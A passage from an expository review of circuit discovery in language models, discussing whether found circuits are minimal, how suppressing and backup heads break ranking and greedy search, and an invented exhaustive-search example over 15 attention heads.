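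In the frozen model, the input to any node t is a constant plus the sum of the contributions

A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

over all its sources s. A researcher can therefore account exactly for the answer's score on that prompt. If the goal is to keep the score above a threshold using as few direct contributions as possible, sorting them gives the smallest set, just as in an additive model.

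Sorting no longer works if the circuit must also not exceed the full model's score. Suppose the contributions are 6, 4, 3, −1 and −5, for a total of 7, and a circuit must come within 0.5 of that. Keeping 4 and 3 is enough, but adding contributions in order of absolute size gives totals of 6, 1, 5, 8 and 7, so this method keeps all five. Finding the fewest contributions involves the hard problem of reaching an exact total, which also arose earlier for linear models.

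Chains of latents also cause problems for ranking. If latent A affects the output only through latent B, keeping A is useless without B, so the pair's effect behaves like the product term that made ranking fail in additive models, even though every connection is linear. In practice, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops edges with small contributions and leaves the final choice of circuit to human experts. This can produce a readable explanation, but it doesn't guarantee any grade of minimality.

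An exact sum also doesn't show that a circuit is faithful. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) divided a model's answer into contributions from its heads and MLP blocks, which summed to the total within 0.05 *nats* (natural-log units). They call this an accounting identity and test faithfulness separately, by replacing the output of the heads outside the circuit.

A graph with frozen attention would show which label the heads in Gao and Gao's model copy, but not why they attend to it. The model's prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. Certain heads compare the new sentence with the earlier ones and attend to labels that followed sentences of the same kind. When Gao and Gao replaced one earlier sentence with one of the opposite kind, the model's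 preference for the right label fell by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 came through the signals that determine where heads attend in the layers that read the labels. *CLT-Forge* (2026) cites a later method that traces how attention arises from interactions between latents.

### Components that work against the answer

The benchmark provides evidence that adding components can lower a circuit's score. Arad and colleagues also report the average share of the full model's logit difference that circuits of different sizes recover. For IOI in GPT-2, the best method averaged 2.43, so at least one of its circuits must have produced more than twice the full model's logit difference in favour of the right name. Adding the rest of the model to that circuit lowers the score to 1, which is the full model's score by definition.

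A circuit can do worse than an empty one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found for another task, with 5% of GPT-2's edges, scored −0.47 on IOI.

Gao and Gao identified some of the responsible components in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They call 24 of its heads "brakes" because these heads lower the score of whichever label came last. Without them, the model is biased towards that label. Removing all 24 nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, raising it by 1.39 nats on new prompts, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Removing 20 heads that read the labels lowered the preference by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads made almost no difference.

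These effects are hard to detect when heads are removed one at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao checked changed the preference by at most 0.12 nats, but jointly removing the 24 heads that most suppressed it raised it by 1.90 nats. A search that removes heads separately could easily discard all 24 as unimportant.

Whether heads that lower the score break monotonicity depends on the test. If a circuit only has to reach a minimum score, including such a head makes it fail only if the score drops below that minimum. If the circuit has to match the full model closely, leaving out such a head can also make it fail, because the score can then be too high. In that case, these heads belong in the explanation. Mueller and colleagues accept both goals and score them separately.

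### Components that act only when others are missing

The paper that first described the IOI circuit also reported *backup heads*, which Chen and colleagues describe as largely inactive until someone removes the heads that normally supply the name. Other researchers found the same kind of compensation between whole layers and named it the *hydra effect*.

A test can still be monotone when a model has backup heads. If either the main head or its backup is enough to pass the test, a circuit with both also passes. But removing only the main head has little effect, so the head looks unnecessary. Greedy deletion may then discard it and keep the backup, leaving a circuit that works but is mostly inactive in the full model.

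Chen and colleagues measured a similar pattern with three edges in GPT-2. The edges form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Cutting one of these three edges does little damage, but cutting a second does much more. If the edges mattered only as a path, the first cut would do all the damage, so something else must compensate for a single cut. After two cuts, accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the model picks the wrong name more often than the right one. If the test were monotone, every pair of these edges would be a blocking set, and every good circuit would need at least two of the three.

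### Are the published circuits minimal?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six known circuits for unnecessary edges. They measured how removing each edge changed the circuit's performance. For comparison, they added random paths, which they assumed do nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of these paths. They drew 10,000 such edges for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the others. An edge counted as unnecessary if there was strong statistical evidence that the effect of removing it was no larger than the individual effects of removing 90% of the random edges.

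Two circuits built into models by hand and two from very small transformers passed the minimality test, but the two from GPT-2 failed. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit could be removed without loss, as could about half of those in the circuit for completing a range of years with a later date. As Shi and colleagues removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily. They attribute this to attention heads that make the correct answer less likely.

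The test removes single edges, so passing it is at best evidence of local minimality. One of the small circuits that passed could still lose a few edges without harm.

Another common check is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the model still performs the task. Passing this check is weak evidence that the circuit is minimal, because a circuit with many useless edges would pass too. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind answers to single questions, found that the rest of the model scored close to random no matter which search method chose the circuit.

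### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided the limits of heuristic searches by using networks small enough to check completely. One network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computes whether exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

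The median number of combined circuits and interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement because they include circuits with unnecessary parts. If a network has one essential circuit and six edges that do nothing, 64 circuits work, but only one is minimal. Counting only subset-minimal circuits would better show how many real alternatives exist. However, Méloux and colleagues state that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

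Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by training switches with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both produced the right name for every IOI prompt but shared only 96 edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

A test with some tolerance will accept many circuits, because many edges make small contributions to the answer and different groups of contributions can have nearly the same sum. For example, thirty contributions have about a billion subsets. If the sums of these subsets all lie between −10 and 10, a range of width 0.2 contains about ten million of them on average.

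A stricter test accepts fewer circuits. When Chen and colleagues trained switches only to favour the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%. Drori's nonsense task also gives reason to doubt that every circuit that passes a loose test reflects how the model normally works, because the search produced behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

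Chen and colleagues conclude that no unique mechanism exists, but some of their results suggest a common core. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits, despite the penalty for reuse. Even one such edge would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. These 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. The three edges in the table above belong to this core, and when Chen and colleagues prohibited them, the search found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. The search found good circuits without these three edges only after Chen and colleagues split IOI into two tasks according to the order of the names. How much circuits have in common thus depends on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour.

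The circuits that Makou and colleagues found also differed more in their edges than in their function. They ran ACDC repeatedly on prompts with common or rare words. Even with words of similar frequency, two circuits in the largest model shared only 38.5% of their combined edges on average. But in all models except the smallest, the edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Most of the other edges were therefore unnecessary. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

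### An exact search among 15 components

When there are only a few candidates, a researcher can replace these heuristics with an exhaustive search. Chen and colleagues tried all 2,048 subsets of their 11-edge core and found that three edges alone give 86.7% accuracy. *MechRL* (2026) also narrows GPT-2's graph before searching it, but then uses a trained policy to remove edges instead of trying every subset.

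The researcher first has to specify the behaviour, the inputs and the patching rule. Gao and Gao found that their circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all when they patched with average activations from ordinary text, but clearly did better when the averages came from similar prompts. Makou and colleagues warn about evaluations that keep all of a component's outgoing edges when the circuit contains only some of them. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

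The choice of components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are similar across examples of a task, but that removing one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much. Circuits of single neurons are more specific to a task but vary between examples.

Suppose the behaviour is IOI, the inputs are 200 prompts, and the candidates are 15 attention heads. The rest of the model stays in place, and candidates outside the circuit receive activations from counterfactual prompts. A circuit passes if its average logit difference is within 0.5 of the full model's, which is 3. In this invented example, only four of the heads matter:

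- The main head adds 3.
- The backup head adds 3, but only if the main head is missing.
- The booster adds 1.
- The brake subtracts 1.

The 15 heads have 32,768 subsets, so the search takes about 6.6 million runs, or 22 minutes at 5,000 short prompts per second. Saving the scores, and not just the passes and failures, lets the researcher try other tolerances later without more runs.

| Heads kept | Score | Result |
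|---|---|---|
| main | 3 | pass |
| main, booster | 4 | fail |
| main, brake | 2 | fail |
| main, booster, brake | 3 | pass |
| backup | 3 | pass |
| booster, brake | 0 | fail |

A circuit passes if it contains at least one of the main head and the backup, and either both or neither of the booster and the brake. That allows six combinations of these four heads. Each of the other 11 heads can be in or out, so 12,288 circuits pass.

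To check monotonicity, the researcher compares every subset with each subset formed by adding one head to it, which gives 15 × 2^14 = 245,760 pairs. The test is monotone over these candidates if no addition turns a pass into a failure, since adding heads one at a time can produce any larger set. Here 12,288 additions (5%) turn a pass into a failure, because adding only the booster or only the brake breaks a working circuit.

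The table of results also shows which circuits are minimal. The smallest are the main head alone and the backup alone. Two larger circuits are locally minimal, each consisting of the booster, the brake and one of these two heads. Greedy deletion always ends at one of the larger circuits, regardless of the order in which it tries the heads. Removing single heads from the full model is even more misleading, because it makes the two heads that can supply the answer look irrelevant. Removing either the main head or the backup changes nothing, while removing either the booster or the brake makes the test fail.

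A useful report would give the grade and the conditions together: "smallest among 15 named heads, on 200 prompts, with counterfactual patching and a tolerance of 0.5; two circuits tie; 5% of additions violate monotonicity." The researcher should then test both circuits on new prompts, because the best of 32,768 candidates may have passed by luck. Checking whether each head is active in an ordinary run would also help, by showing that the backup is not.

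The result can change completely depending on which heads are on the list of candidates. If the backup were not on the list, it would stay in place and the empty set would pass, so the researcher would conclude that none of the 15 heads is needed. Patching everything outside the list avoids this mistake, but then the 15 heads have to produce the behaviour on their own. Choosing heads only by their individual effects is also risky. A better list would include heads with negative effects and heads that become important after the strongest ones are removed.

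### Is the smallest circuit the right goal?

Some researchers doubt that a smallest circuit is worth finding. In the example, the main head alone is a smallest circuit, but it leaves out the backup, which makes the model robust, and the booster and brake, which affect its ordinary output. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. Gao and Gao give up on a minimal set because no single reading head or brake is necessary in their models. They report groups of heads instead and compare each group with random groups. Three strong reading heads could not replace the other seventeen, even when the output of the three was amplified, which suggests that the seventeen carry information of their own.

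This is a good reason not to present a smallest circuit as the whole mechanism, but the grade of minimality is still worth reporting. Without it, if one study reports a circuit of 12 heads and another a circuit of 20 for the same behaviour, readers cannot tell whether the model has two mechanisms or the second study kept eight useless heads. The circuits are real alternatives if both are subset-minimal under the same test, but if the larger one is only quasi-minimal, it may contain the smaller one.

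Minimal sets can also describe redundancy if the researcher reports all of them. In the example, the two smallest circuits show that the main head and the backup can replace each other, and removing components one at a time from the full model reveals the booster and the brake. The exhaustive search provides both kinds of evidence here, but it cannot do so for a function that about 90 heads share, such as reading labels in Qwen3-4B. For such a function, group comparisons like Gao and Gao's are more informative, although they do not reach any grade of minimality.
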